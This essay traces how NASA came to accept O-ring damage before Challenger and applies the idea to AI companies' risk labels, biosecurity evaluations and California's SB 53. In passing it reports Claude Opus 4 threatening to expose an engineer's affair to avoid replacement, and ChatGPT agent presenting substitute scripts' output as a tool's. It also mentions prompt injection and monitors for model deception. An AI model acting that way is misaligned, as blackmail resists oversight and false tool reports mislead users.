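The fullest record is the June 1986 report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission. Each of the shuttle's boosters was a stack of steel cases filled with fuel. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a secondary that served as its backup, sealed each joint between cases, and putty shielded both rings from the heat. Neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings, let alone burn them.

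In 1977 engineers tested a case by filling it with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor. They expected the joint to close under pressure, but it opened by as much as 0.052 inches. Thiokol doubted that this would cause significant problems. At NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, the engineer Leon Ray wrote that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. In January 1979 his branch chief signed a memo, drafted by Ray, that objected to Thiokol's position in similar terms. The commission found no reply. NASA kept the joint but used larger rings and thicker shims.

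NASA had severity labels for shuttle parts. In November 1980 it placed the joint in category 1R, meaning that total failure of the joint could destroy the shuttle but the joint had a backup (R stood for redundancy). Further tests persuaded Marshall's managers that the secondary ring might not seal once the joint had opened, and in December 1982 they removed the R. Since NASA's rules required such systems to survive a single failure, the joint now needed a waiver. Headquarters granted one in March 1983, a week before the next flight.

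This relabelling is the closest parallel in the shuttle's history to a high-risk label on an AI model, and it changed little. Managers told the Rogers Commission that they had still expected the backup to work except in rare cases. Long after the change, documents at Thiokol and Marshall still listed the joint under its old label, 1R.

### How the damage became normal

Inspectors found heat damage or signs of escaped gas at the boosters' main seals after 14 of the 24 flights before Challenger's last. They found neither after nine flights, and they couldn't inspect the boosters from the remaining flight because those sank at sea. The table draws on the commission's data. In it, "erosion" means that gas burned away part of an O-ring, and "blow-by" means that gas got past an O-ring before it sealed. Field joints connected the segments of the booster case, and nozzle joints attached the exhaust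 nozzle.

| Flight | Launch | Joint temperature | Field joints | Nozzle joints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-2 | November 1981 | 70°F | Erosion | None |
| STS-6 | April 1983 | 67°F | None | Heat |
| 41-B | February 1984 | 57°F | Erosion | Erosion |
| 41-C | April 1984 | 63°F | Heat | Erosion |
| 41-D | August 1984 | 70°F | Erosion | Erosion, blow-by |
| 51-C | January 1985 | 53°F | Erosion, blow-by | Blow-by |
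| 51-D | April 1985 | 67°F | None | Erosion |
| 51-B | April 1985 | 75°F | None | Erosion, blow-by |
| 51-G | June 1985 | 70°F | None | Erosion, blow-by |
| 51-F | July 1985 | 81°F | None | Heat |
| 51-I | August 1985 | 76°F | None | Erosion |
| 61-A | October 1985 | 75°F | Blow-by | Erosion |
| 61-B | November 1985 | 76°F | None | Erosion, blow-by |
| 61-C | January 1986 | 58°F | Erosion | Erosion, blow-by |

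The first O-ring damage got the least attention. On STS-2, gas burned 0.053 inches into a primary O-ring, the deepest such erosion inspectors ever found in a recovered field joint. Nobody reported it to the top-level review before the next flight, and Marshall's problem-tracking system had no entry for it. This doesn't fit the idea that repetition simply wore attention down, because the first case should then have drawn the most.

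Serious scrutiny of the O-rings began with shuttle flight 41-B in 1984. Thiokol filed a problem report and calculated that a gas jet could burn away at most 0.090 inches of an O-ring. In a laboratory test, an O-ring with 0.095 inches removed had still sealed. NASA's top-level review approved the next flight based on that 0.005-inch margin, "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion". NASA also ordered a formal review of the joints, and Thiokol delivered its final response 15 months after its first plan.

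One precaution made damage more common. Before each flight, technicians blew air between the two rings to check that they sealed. The air could open holes in the putty, which let hot gas shoot through onto the rings. As the test pressure on the nozzle joints rose from 50 to 100 and then 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with nozzle damage rose from 12% to 56% and then 88%. Thiokol and NASA knew about the holes but kept the higher pressure, because at lower pressures the putty could hide a ring that was not sealing.

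Flight 51-B had a kind of damage that the model did not account for. A primary ring never sealed and eroded by 0.171 inches, and the secondary ring eroded too. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, called it "a new and significant event". In July 1985 he imposed a launch constraint, which barred further flights until somebody resolved the problem or gave sufficient reason to think it would not recur. He then waived the constraint for each of the six flights before Challenger's last. His staff had traced the failure to the weaker leak test, and they expected the stronger one to expose any ring that could not seal.

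Vaughan found the same sequence each time. With the later reviews in view, it runs as follows:

1. Inspectors find an anomaly, such as a burned ring, that the design did not allow for.
2. Officials acknowledge the possible danger and have engineers review the evidence.
3. The engineers explain the damage and estimate how bad it could get.
4. Officials formally accept the risk, and the shuttle flies.
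5. The shuttle returns, and the accepted damage becomes the baseline for judging the next anomaly.

The last step contributed most to NASA's acceptance of the damage. Reviewers compared each burned ring with earlier burned rings, and seldom with the original expectation that no ring would burn. They could then accurately describe new damage as within NASA's experience.

### The night before the launch

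On the afternoon of 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the temperature at the launch site might fall to 18°F overnight. Cold stiffens the rubber in the rings. In a bench test the previous year, a ring at 100°F had stayed in contact with a moving metal surface, and one at 75°F had lost contact for 2.4 seconds. A ring at 50°F had still not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test.

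That evening they told NASA their concerns by telephone, according to testimony to the Rogers Commission. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F, the lowest joint temperature on any earlier flight. Even the engineers who opposed the launch had set their limit at the temperature of that flight, 51-C, which had returned with burned seals, some of the worst damage so far.

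When asked to quantify his concern, Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers most worried about the cold, said he had no data to do so. Another participant pointed out that gas had also got past the rings on a flight at 75°F. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was appalled at the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that the joint had had no temperature limit until then, and that Thiokol wanted to create one on the eve of a launch.

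Thiokol asked for a five-minute break, which lasted about thirty minutes. Boisjoly and a colleague argued against launching until they could see that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company then recommended launching. Lund later testified that Thiokol had always had to show NASA it was ready to fly, but that night, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". The joint was at about 31°F when Challenger lifted off.

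### People who followed the rules

Vaughan set out to study an organization that broke rules, and NASA seemed to be one. She told Columbia Magazine in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* that the commission's report had suggested "amoral, calculating managers". But in the National Archives, she found that the commission had misunderstood the technical language NASA's managers used, and that NASA had consistently followed a clear decision procedure, which included the waivers.

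Mulloy's conduct that night fits her account. He did not pass Thiokol's objections on to the officials who made the final launch decision, because no launch rule had been broken and he considered the question settled at his level. The Rogers Commission also found that NASA had followed its review process "in a procedural sense", but concluded that those officials would very probably have stopped the launch if they had known all the facts.

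NASA managers did not always follow the reporting rules, which required them to pass launch constraints up to the next level. The commission found that the next level did not know about this one. Vaughan attributes such gaps to what she calls structural secrecy, which *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* describes as a lack of communication between NASA's layers. Information can be lost this way without anyone hiding it. After the cold flight in January 1985, an 18-page briefing linked low temperature to blow-by, but the single chart that replaced it at the top-level review did not mention temperature.

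Meanwhile, concern was growing in the lower ranks. In July 1985 Boisjoly warned his managers in writing that a joint failure could kill the crew. In October Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager, opened a report with "HELP!" and complained of constant delays to the team working on the seals. When a commissioner asked whether he had told anyone that Thiokol should stop shipping motors, Ebeling replied, "Unfortunately, not to the right people." In December Thiokol asked NASA to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, although nobody had fixed it. Brian Russell, the engineer who drafted the request, told the commission that he did so because he was asked to.

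### Foam becomes a repair job

NASA spent 32 months redesigning the boosters, then flew 87 more missions. In 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank during Columbia's launch and struck the left wing. The damaged shuttle broke up during re-entry, killing its crew of seven.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) blamed NASA's organizational culture as much as the foam. Foam loss violated the shuttle's design requirements, but managers had come to treat it as a "turnaround" problem, to be repaired between flights. On an Atlantis mission a few months earlier, a large piece of foam had hit one of the boosters. Spaceflight Now reported that managers ordered engineers to look at redesigns but did not class the loss as an in-flight anomaly, which would have restricted further flights. The O-ring problem, by contrast, had led to a launch constraint,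 although Mulloy waived it.

After Challenger, NASA appointed new directors at three of its centres and created a central safety office. But the board found that too little concern about unexpected performance, a silent safety programme and schedule pressure had returned. The board makes a strong case, but its report is not fully independent support for Vaughan's theory, because she wrote most of the chapter that compares the two accidents.

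### Hindsight and lucky flights

Investigators who know that a seal failed will read old memos about seals as warnings. *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall center, summarizes the Rogers Commission's finding as a failure to prevent a "predictable accident", but the accident looked less predictable in 1983. The headquarters official who signed the waiver recalled that people in the programme considered the booster one of their least worrying components. The shuttle's joint resembled the Titan rocket's, and more than a thousand Titan joints had flown without a failure.

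The memos show that people worried before the accident, but hindsight may exaggerate how much the danger stood out at the time. Judging that would require knowing how many similar memos engineers had written about parts that never failed.

During the teleconference, managers compared the temperatures of only the flights that had damage, which ranged from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern. When the commission included the undamaged flights, it found field-joint damage on all four flights at 63°F or below and on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights, out of 23 with boosters to inspect, would include the four coldest is about 1 in 250. All four also came after the stronger leak test was introduced, but among the 15 flights that had that test, the chance is still only about 1 in 90. Both figures somewhat overstate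 the evidence that temperature mattered, because the 63°F cut-off was chosen after the accident. Still, anyone at NASA or Thiokol could have graphed damage against temperature for all the flights before the launch.

Another objection is that most accepted anomalies do no harm. Shuttles with damaged seals came home 14 times, and an agency that grounded its fleet for every anomaly would rarely fly. Accepting a departure from the design can be right if tests show that the design was too strict. A run of safe flights is much weaker grounds. Even if each flight had a 5% risk of disaster, 14 safe returns would still have been about as likely as not. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, compared accepting damage because earlier flights had survived it to Russian roulette.

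Vaughan's theory also comes from cases chosen because they ended in disaster. It explains how an organization can lose sight of a growing risk, but it gives no estimate of how often that leads to an accident.

### Rehberger's warning about AI

In 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's term to AI in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red. He used it for "the gradual and systemic over-reliance on LLM [large language model] outputs", especially in agents, which are AI systems that take actions on a user's behalf. He argued that LLMs are unreliable components and that system designers should not trust them.

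The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, connected the post to prompt injection, in which a model carries out instructions that an attacker has planted in material it reads, such as a web page. Willison asked whether anyone would care about the weakness before it had caused serious economic harm. A company whose agents run for a year without such an attack may loosen its checks, much as NASA grew used to burned rings. Willison described deviance as ignoring safety protocols or relaxing standards, but Vaughan found that an organization can come to accept a danger while following its procedures.

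Rehberger was writing about trust in model output, and the idea does not automatically apply to risk labels. A third High designation is not in itself a deviation, because a safety framework prescribes safeguards for dangerous models. The equivalent of a burned O-ring would be an event that the framework or test plan had ruled out, such as an agent reaching a network it should not have been able to reach.

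### What to look for inside an AI company

To say that an AI company is normalizing deviance, an observer would have to find most of the following:

- Before the event, the company had written down an expectation or limit that the event then violated.
- Staff noticed the violation and reviewed it. If nobody noticed, the problem is poor monitoring.
- Officials accepted it mainly because earlier violations had done no harm, without a fix or a test that could have proved them wrong.
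- The next review compared the new event with the last accepted one instead of the original limit.
- Temporary exceptions kept being renewed, perhaps by the same person who had imposed the restriction.
- Doubts in the engineers' reports were missing from the summaries that reached the people who approve releases.
- Staff who wanted to delay a release had to prove it dangerous, although the company's rules required proof that it was safe.
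- The company marked problems as closed before anyone had fixed them.

Any one of these can have an innocent explanation. A company may raise a limit because better tests show that the old one was too strict, and it can publish those tests. An employee who secretly skips a required check is committing misconduct, which is a different failure from normalization. A halt that lasted until engineers had fixed the cause and verified the fix would be strong evidence against normalization.

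System cards and frameworks can show a changed threshold or a repeated exception, but most of these signs would appear only in internal records, such as OpenAI's alerts before the Hugging Face breach. The Rogers Commission could trace the O-ring problem flight by flight because it had NASA's and Thiokol's memos and could question the people who wrote them.

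## The biology designations of 2025: Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and the models that followed

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections. On 17 July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry. Both labels were precautionary. Three weeks after the ChatGPT agent label, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the same one in nearly the same words. Because so little changed between those two labels, GPT-5 is about as close as real cases come to a test of how repetition affects attention.

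### A model that Anthropic could not clear

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was safe enough for the ordinary ASL-2 protections but had improved on tasks related to biological weapons. After launching Sonnet 3.7, and before testing its next top model, the company decided to give the new model stronger protections even if it had not yet established that they were necessary. It wanted them ready early and expected to need practice in running them.

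The tests then failed to clear Claude Opus 4. Anthropic distinguishes rule-out tests, which can show that a model falls below a threshold, from rule-in tests, which can show that it has crossed one. Rule-in tests are harder to run because they usually need trials with people. Anthropic wrote in the model's system card that it had concentrated on ruling danger out. A company that works this way can be unable to rule out a danger that no one has demonstrated.

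The most direct evidence came from an exercise in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group had only basic internet resources, while others could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The control group scored 25% on average, and the people with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, or 2.53 times as high.

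Anthropic's analysis had put significant additional risk at a ratio of 5 or more, and acceptable risk at 2.8 or less. Claude Opus 4's ratio was within the acceptable range, and every participant's plan contained critical failures. But the groups were small, and each average had a margin of error of 13 percentage points. If both averages were off by the full margin in opposite directions, the true ratio could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3. Anthropic concluded that the result was too close to rule out ASL-3.

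Other tests gave mixed results. In one set of virology tasks that the model performed by itself, it scored 0.83, above the 0.80 threshold Anthropic had set for concluding that the danger was present. In another it scored 0.72, in the range that called for more study. It beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, far short of the threshold of 27. Two earlier Claude models had each beaten them on 18. Deloitte's specialists saw substantially more risk in parts of the process, but also errors that would have stopped many attackers.

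Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model with a planning ratio of 1.70, on the same day as Claude Opus 4 but kept it under ASL-2. Outsiders could therefore tell from the first ASL-3 label which of the two new models deserved more scrutiny.

The announcement called the decision "a precautionary and provisional action", as quoted in Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. It was provisional in that Anthropic promised, in *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, to keep testing and said it might remove or adjust the protections if the model turned out to be below the threshold.

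### ChatGPT agent and the sum of small gains

OpenAI had explained its approach in its June forecast, *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025). The company considered it unacceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding how strong its safeguards should be. It had already added early versions of them to existing models such as o3, which it rated below High.

ChatGPT agent's test results were not dramatically better than those of its predecessors. In the system card, OpenAI described its earlier models as "already on the cusp" of High and reasoned that several recent gains, each of which might look minor, could together carry a model over the threshold. Anthropic had the same worry in May. It gave little weight to one biology test whose scores had barely changed between models, because such comparisons can have what it called a "frog-boiling effect". Both companies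 were trying to avoid the NASA reviewers' habit of comparing each burned O-ring with the last one they had accepted.

The evidence on ChatGPT agent included these results:

- On 350 virology troubleshooting questions, it scored no higher than earlier models, though all of them beat the average human score of 40%.
- On 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols, it did better than any earlier OpenAI model in the comparison but worse than the median of 19 scientists with doctorates (42%).
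- On questions about know-how that scientists rarely write down, it beat the 80th-percentile expert (63%) but fell short of the experts' consensus answers (80%).
- On ten very hard questions from SecureBio, a biosecurity group, it answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5.

The last result looks like the clearest advance partly because SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong and that depended on searching the literature, which ChatGPT agent was built to do. SecureBio's testers still thought this ability would help a malicious user, because the agent could find obscure publications and combine many steps into one answer. Some of the agent's failures would hamper such a user. When it could not run a biological design tool, it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the tool's.

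OpenAI also asked seven biosecurity experts to spend three to five hours each with a version that did not refuse requests. They thought it could help users substantially, especially graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience. An inexperienced user would still need practical skills and judgement, and the model's mistakes could waste months of a semi-experienced user's work and thousands of dollars. OpenAI's High threshold concerns novices, but the experts' strongest evidence was about people with more training, which helps explain why the company said only that it could not rule out the danger.

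### Who reacted

Journalists reacted first. On launch day, TIME published an exclusive on Claude Opus 4, Perrigo's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. It quoted Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, on whether a user could make something like COVID: "our modeling suggests that this might be possible". Kaplan added that Anthropic did not know for sure that the model was risky. Perrigo noted that breaking the voluntary policy carried no outside penalty beyond possible damage to the company's reputation.

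A day later, Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) led with a test from the same system card in which Claude Opus 4, given fictional emails, threatened to expose an engineer's affair to avoid being replaced. The article didn't mention the Level 3 label, or that it was Anthropic's first, until further down.

The hardest questions came from Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist who writes the newsletter Obsolete. He noticed that Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. A spokesperson told him that the 2023 policy was outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision. After he published, Anthropic added that its current policy contained capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely replied in an update that the policy still lacked the detailed warning-sign tests promised in the original. He had used the label as a reason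 to check an old commitment, which is the kind of scrutiny a designation should make easier.

OpenAI's label drew more direct headlines. The company's June forecast had already led Axios to publish *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), in which Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the company was worried about novices copying known threats, not about new ones. The day after ChatGPT Agent launched in July, Nolan (2025) reported in the opening paragraph of Fortune's *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid dangerous bioweapon development* that the agent was the first product OpenAI had classed as "high" for biological risk.

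Some of this coverage overstated OpenAI's claim. Nolan wrote that the label "means the model can provide meaningful assistance" to novices, and only later in the article reported that OpenAI had no definitive evidence of this. Five days after the launch, Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) quoted OpenAI's phrase about helping a novice to cause severe harm, but left out the part of the sentence about the missing evidence. Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, called the risk "very real" but conceded in the same social media post that the company could not say for sure. Overstatements like these make a precautionary label easier to mistake for a false alarm later.

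Biosecurity specialists mostly approved. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, published *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards* by its consultant Nikki Teran. Teran praised OpenAI for acting without waiting for definitive evidence. She described OpenAI's traffic-light scheme, which blocks direct requests for help with weapons, gives only general answers on material with both harmful and legitimate uses, and allows basic science. OpenAI expected that building a weapon would take weeks or months of questions, so it also watched for patterns over time.

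Teran then asked how well the scheme would resist people who tried to trick the model, how OpenAI would vet researchers who needed fuller access, and how quickly it would catch a determined attacker. The system card could not contain the answers, and she wrote that the real test would be how the protections performed over the coming months. Answering her questions would take continued attention after the launch, but every dated news story mentioned here about the two labels appeared within five days of the model's release.

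Government officials were involved mainly before the launches. British and American government institutes provided Anthropic with analysis of chemical risks, and the US National Nuclear Security Administration tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks under a partnership begun in 2024. OpenAI also worked with government testers and invited government researchers to a biodefence meeting in July. Neither designation is known to have led to a hearing, a formal question or an order.

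NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) reported the first serious bipartisan legislation to require suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences. The bill would guard against the danger the labels describe, but it is weak evidence that the labels influenced Congress, because screening was on the government's agenda before ChatGPT agent existed. OpenAI's June post had already referred to an executive order on screening.

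### The same label on GPT-5 and its successors

In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI introduced the label with the words "Similarly to ChatGPT agent" and applied it to the version that reasons at length before answering.

A precautionary label is hard to remove, because tests that cannot rule out a danger in one model will seldom rule it out in a more capable successor. To drop the label, a company would need either a weaker model or better evidence about how much its models help novices. The company and its readers therefore learn little from each repeated label.

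A year later the label had spread to everyday products. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Update* covered GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, in an update that gave free ChatGPT users a new default model. OpenAI treated both models as High in biology and chemistry and in cybersecurity, and announced this in one sentence. The label had set one new product apart from the rest of ChatGPT in July 2025, but by August 2026 it no longer helped an outsider choose which OpenAI model to examine.

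Anthropic also kept its ASL-3 protections for later Claude models, but in 2026 it renamed the threshold behind them CB-1. The wording is close to the 2025 version but no longer covers radiological and nuclear weapons. Anyone counting repeated warnings has to treat "ASL-3" and "CB-1" as nearly the same warning, and an occasional reader could easily mistake the new name for a new finding.

### Counting headlines

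As a simple check for declining coverage, the table shows whether the same five outlets, Reuters, the Associated Press (AP), the BBC, Axios and Fortune, named the designation or the danger behind it in a headline or opening paragraph. It includes OpenAI's June forecast because many readers first saw the warning there.

| Outlet | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | OpenAI's forecast, June 2025 | ChatGPT agent, July 2025 |
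|---|---|---|---|
| Axios | Label lower down | Headline and opening | None found |
| Fortune | None found | Headline | Headline and opening |
| Reuters | None found | None found | None found |
| AP | None found | None found | None found |
| BBC | None found | None found | None found |
| Headline or opening | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The set includes Fortune's June article, *OpenAI warns its future models will have a higher risk of aiding bioweapons development* (Nolan, 2025). Outside the set, TIME and Semafor put the stricter safeguards or the danger in their headlines, as did the trade publication The Decoder with *Anthropic introduces Claude 4 models and activates strict safety standards*.

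These numbers come from an incomplete archive of news stories, so "none found" does not mean that an outlet ignored the label. The search also did not cover GPT-5 or the later repeats, so it cannot show whether coverage fell. Coverage seems to have been modest from the start. The first label has the lowest count in the table, and the forecast, which was not a designation, has the highest. A later drop from so low a level would be hard to detect.

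Five outlets are too few to settle the matter, even with a complete archive. Suppose each outlet has a one-in-five chance of featuring any given label, however often the company has used it before. The chance that none of the five features the next one is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A fall from one outlet in July to none in August would then be quite likely even without habituation. A better study would cover several dozen outlets for the same number of days after each launch and count mentions lower down in stories separately.

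There are also reasons other than habituation to expect less coverage of the GPT-5 label:

- GPT-5 was a much bigger launch than ChatGPT agent, and many users and commentators found it disappointing. Reporters had a ready story about whether AI progress was slowing down, and a warning of danger fitted it badly.
- OpenAI had released two models that anyone could download and modify two days earlier, so the company was already in the news for something else.
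- Novelty had been part of the story for the earlier labels. Fortune and Axios both told readers that a company had used its label for the first time, and Perrigo called the Claude launch the policy's first real test. No later model could offer that.

The last reason is hard to separate from habituation, since an editor who drops a story because it is no longer new is responding less to a repeated signal. But the editor may still believe the warning and return to it when something changes. In line with Teran's questions, a reporter covering GPT-5's label could have asked how the safeguards had performed since July or what evidence had been added. Such reporting, if anyone did it, would be better evidence of lasting attention than another headline repeating the word "bioweapon".

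### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The planning exercise for Claude Opus 4 measured what people could write down. Anthropic admitted that it did not know how much hands-on skill mattered compared with knowledge. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a laboratory. Between late June and late August 2025, 153 people had 39 four-hour sessions to work through a set of tasks. The tasks modelled the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in.

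Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. The team randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet along with the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the filters that block dangerous content. Participants received safety training but no laboratory instruction, and they had to work out for themselves which materials to use. The people judging the results did not know which group a sample came from.

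The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

Other measures leaned towards a small benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied a novice's chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis after the trial because so few people had finished the individual tasks, so it deserves less weight than one planned in advance.

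Both groups of participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it helped them less, while people without it came to think it would have helped them more. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents in the assembly task, and heavier AI users did no better at growing cells.

The low success rates make the main result hard to interpret. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. With the rates they saw, they estimated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

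The trial does not settle whether the 2025 labels were justified. Most novices failed with or without AI, so it does not support the stronger headlines, but it also did not show that the models' help was trivial. Its upper limit of 2.62 is not directly comparable to Anthropic's 2.8, because Anthropic compared scores for written plans, while the trial compared how often people succeeded at the bench. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants did not have to join the tasks into one continuous project. AI might help with those parts more than with pipetting, or the extra difficulty might defeat even more novices.

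The trial also covered the two companies' labelled models unevenly. Participants could use Claude Opus 4 throughout, but GPT-5 was available for only the last 12 of the 39 sessions, and ChatGPT agent is not among the models listed.

The result is even weaker evidence about the High and CB-1 models of 2026, because those models are more capable and people have probably become better at using them. Hong and colleagues warned against reading their figures as an estimate of the worst case, or of what AI could do with better tools built around it. Anyone who cites the 5.2% to dismiss a label on a 2026 model is relying on results from models that OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced, though defenders of the label have no comparable trial to cite either. Trials may struggle to keep pace with new models. OpenAI and Anthropic each released one during this trial, and the results came out six months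 after the last session.

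## The first "High" label in cybersecurity and the laws that require a report

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model built to write and run code over long tasks. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. In the system card, OpenAI called this a precaution, in much the same words it had used for its 2025 biology labels. OpenAI also treated the model as High in biology, as it had "other recent models", and the card covered this in one sentence.

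OpenAI had predicted in its card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max the previous November that models would cross the threshold "in the near future". The label changed little for most customers. OpenAI's developer page *Cyber Safety* describes training the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing credentials. Automated monitors also check for suspicious activity and send high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, a model with weaker hacking skills. OpenAI expected this to affect a very small portion of traffic.

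Some journalists noticed the label at once. Fortune (2026) led its launch-day story with the danger and quoted a post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announcing the first "high" for cybersecurity. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new coding model GPT-5.3-Codex helped build itself during training and deployment* mentioned the label only in its closing sentence, which described it as precautionary. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on the same day, as the blogger thezvi noted in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, so reporters also had a rival launch to cover.

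Within five days, the label had also led to an accusation of lawbreaking. Neither of the 2025 biology labels is known to have led to one, but no law of this kind was in force in 2025.

### The Midas Project's accusation

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, had taken effect on 1 January. Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, a law firm's overview, calls it the first law in the United States to regulate developers of frontier AI (the most capable models). Among other things, it requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

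On 10 February, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, had accused OpenAI of not following its own safety framework. The framework calls for special safeguards around a model rated High in cybersecurity, to protect against misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deceiving its operators or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex.

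OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". It had tried to clarify the wording in the system card, which said that the extra safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said its tests and its Safety Advisory Group had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests.

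The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led the world on tests of completing tasks alone. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that even if they were ambiguous, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

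OpenAI's position is defensible in substance, since a model that cannot work for long by itself has fewer chances to sabotage anything. But the company was inconsistent in how it handled inconclusive tests. It assumed that the model was High in cybersecurity, yet assumed that it lacked long-range autonomy, which let the company avoid the extra safeguards. It also announced its narrower reading of the framework in the same document as the release, so outsiders could not object beforehand. Publishing an amendment to the framework before the release would have looked less like one of NASA's waivers.

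The Midas Project made its accusation in public, and Nolan reported no formal complaint to the state. Only California's attorney general can sue under SB 53. His office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No enforcement action over GPT-5.3-Codex is publicly known. The office may have investigated and found no violation, or it may never have investigated.

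In September, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported a further accusation from the Midas Project. The watchdog said OpenAI had released the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without assigning any of the risk tiers described in its Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI had published the framework in May to satisfy the new laws. In it, the company promised to place each new model in one of three tiers for each of four dangers: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

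OpenAI said it was confident that it complied. It had tested the models under the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and it said the newer document explained how its practices fit the regulations. That leaves a gap, because the Preparedness Framework has no category for loss of control. September's accusation is also much easier to check than February's, because anyone can see whether a system card contains a tier without interpreting a sentence or measuring autonomy.

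### What California requires

SB 53 doesn't mention OpenAI's "High" or "Critical" labels, so they have no legal effect by themselves. But the law makes the company's promises enforceable, including whatever it promised to do when a model gets one of those labels. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Forlini.

Its main duties fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must:

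- publish its framework, review it every year, and publish any material change with its reasons within 30 days
- publish a transparency report with each new model, summarizing its assessment of catastrophic risks and the part outside evaluators played
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally
- report a "critical safety incident" to that office within 15 days of discovering it, and tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger

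A system card can serve as the transparency report, so a company that already publishes one may have little to add. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It defines that as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage.

SB 53 requires developers to produce many documents, but it clearly requires officials to read only one kind and judge whether they are sound. The Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports that developers send. No official has to read a framework or a transparency report, or approve a model before its release.

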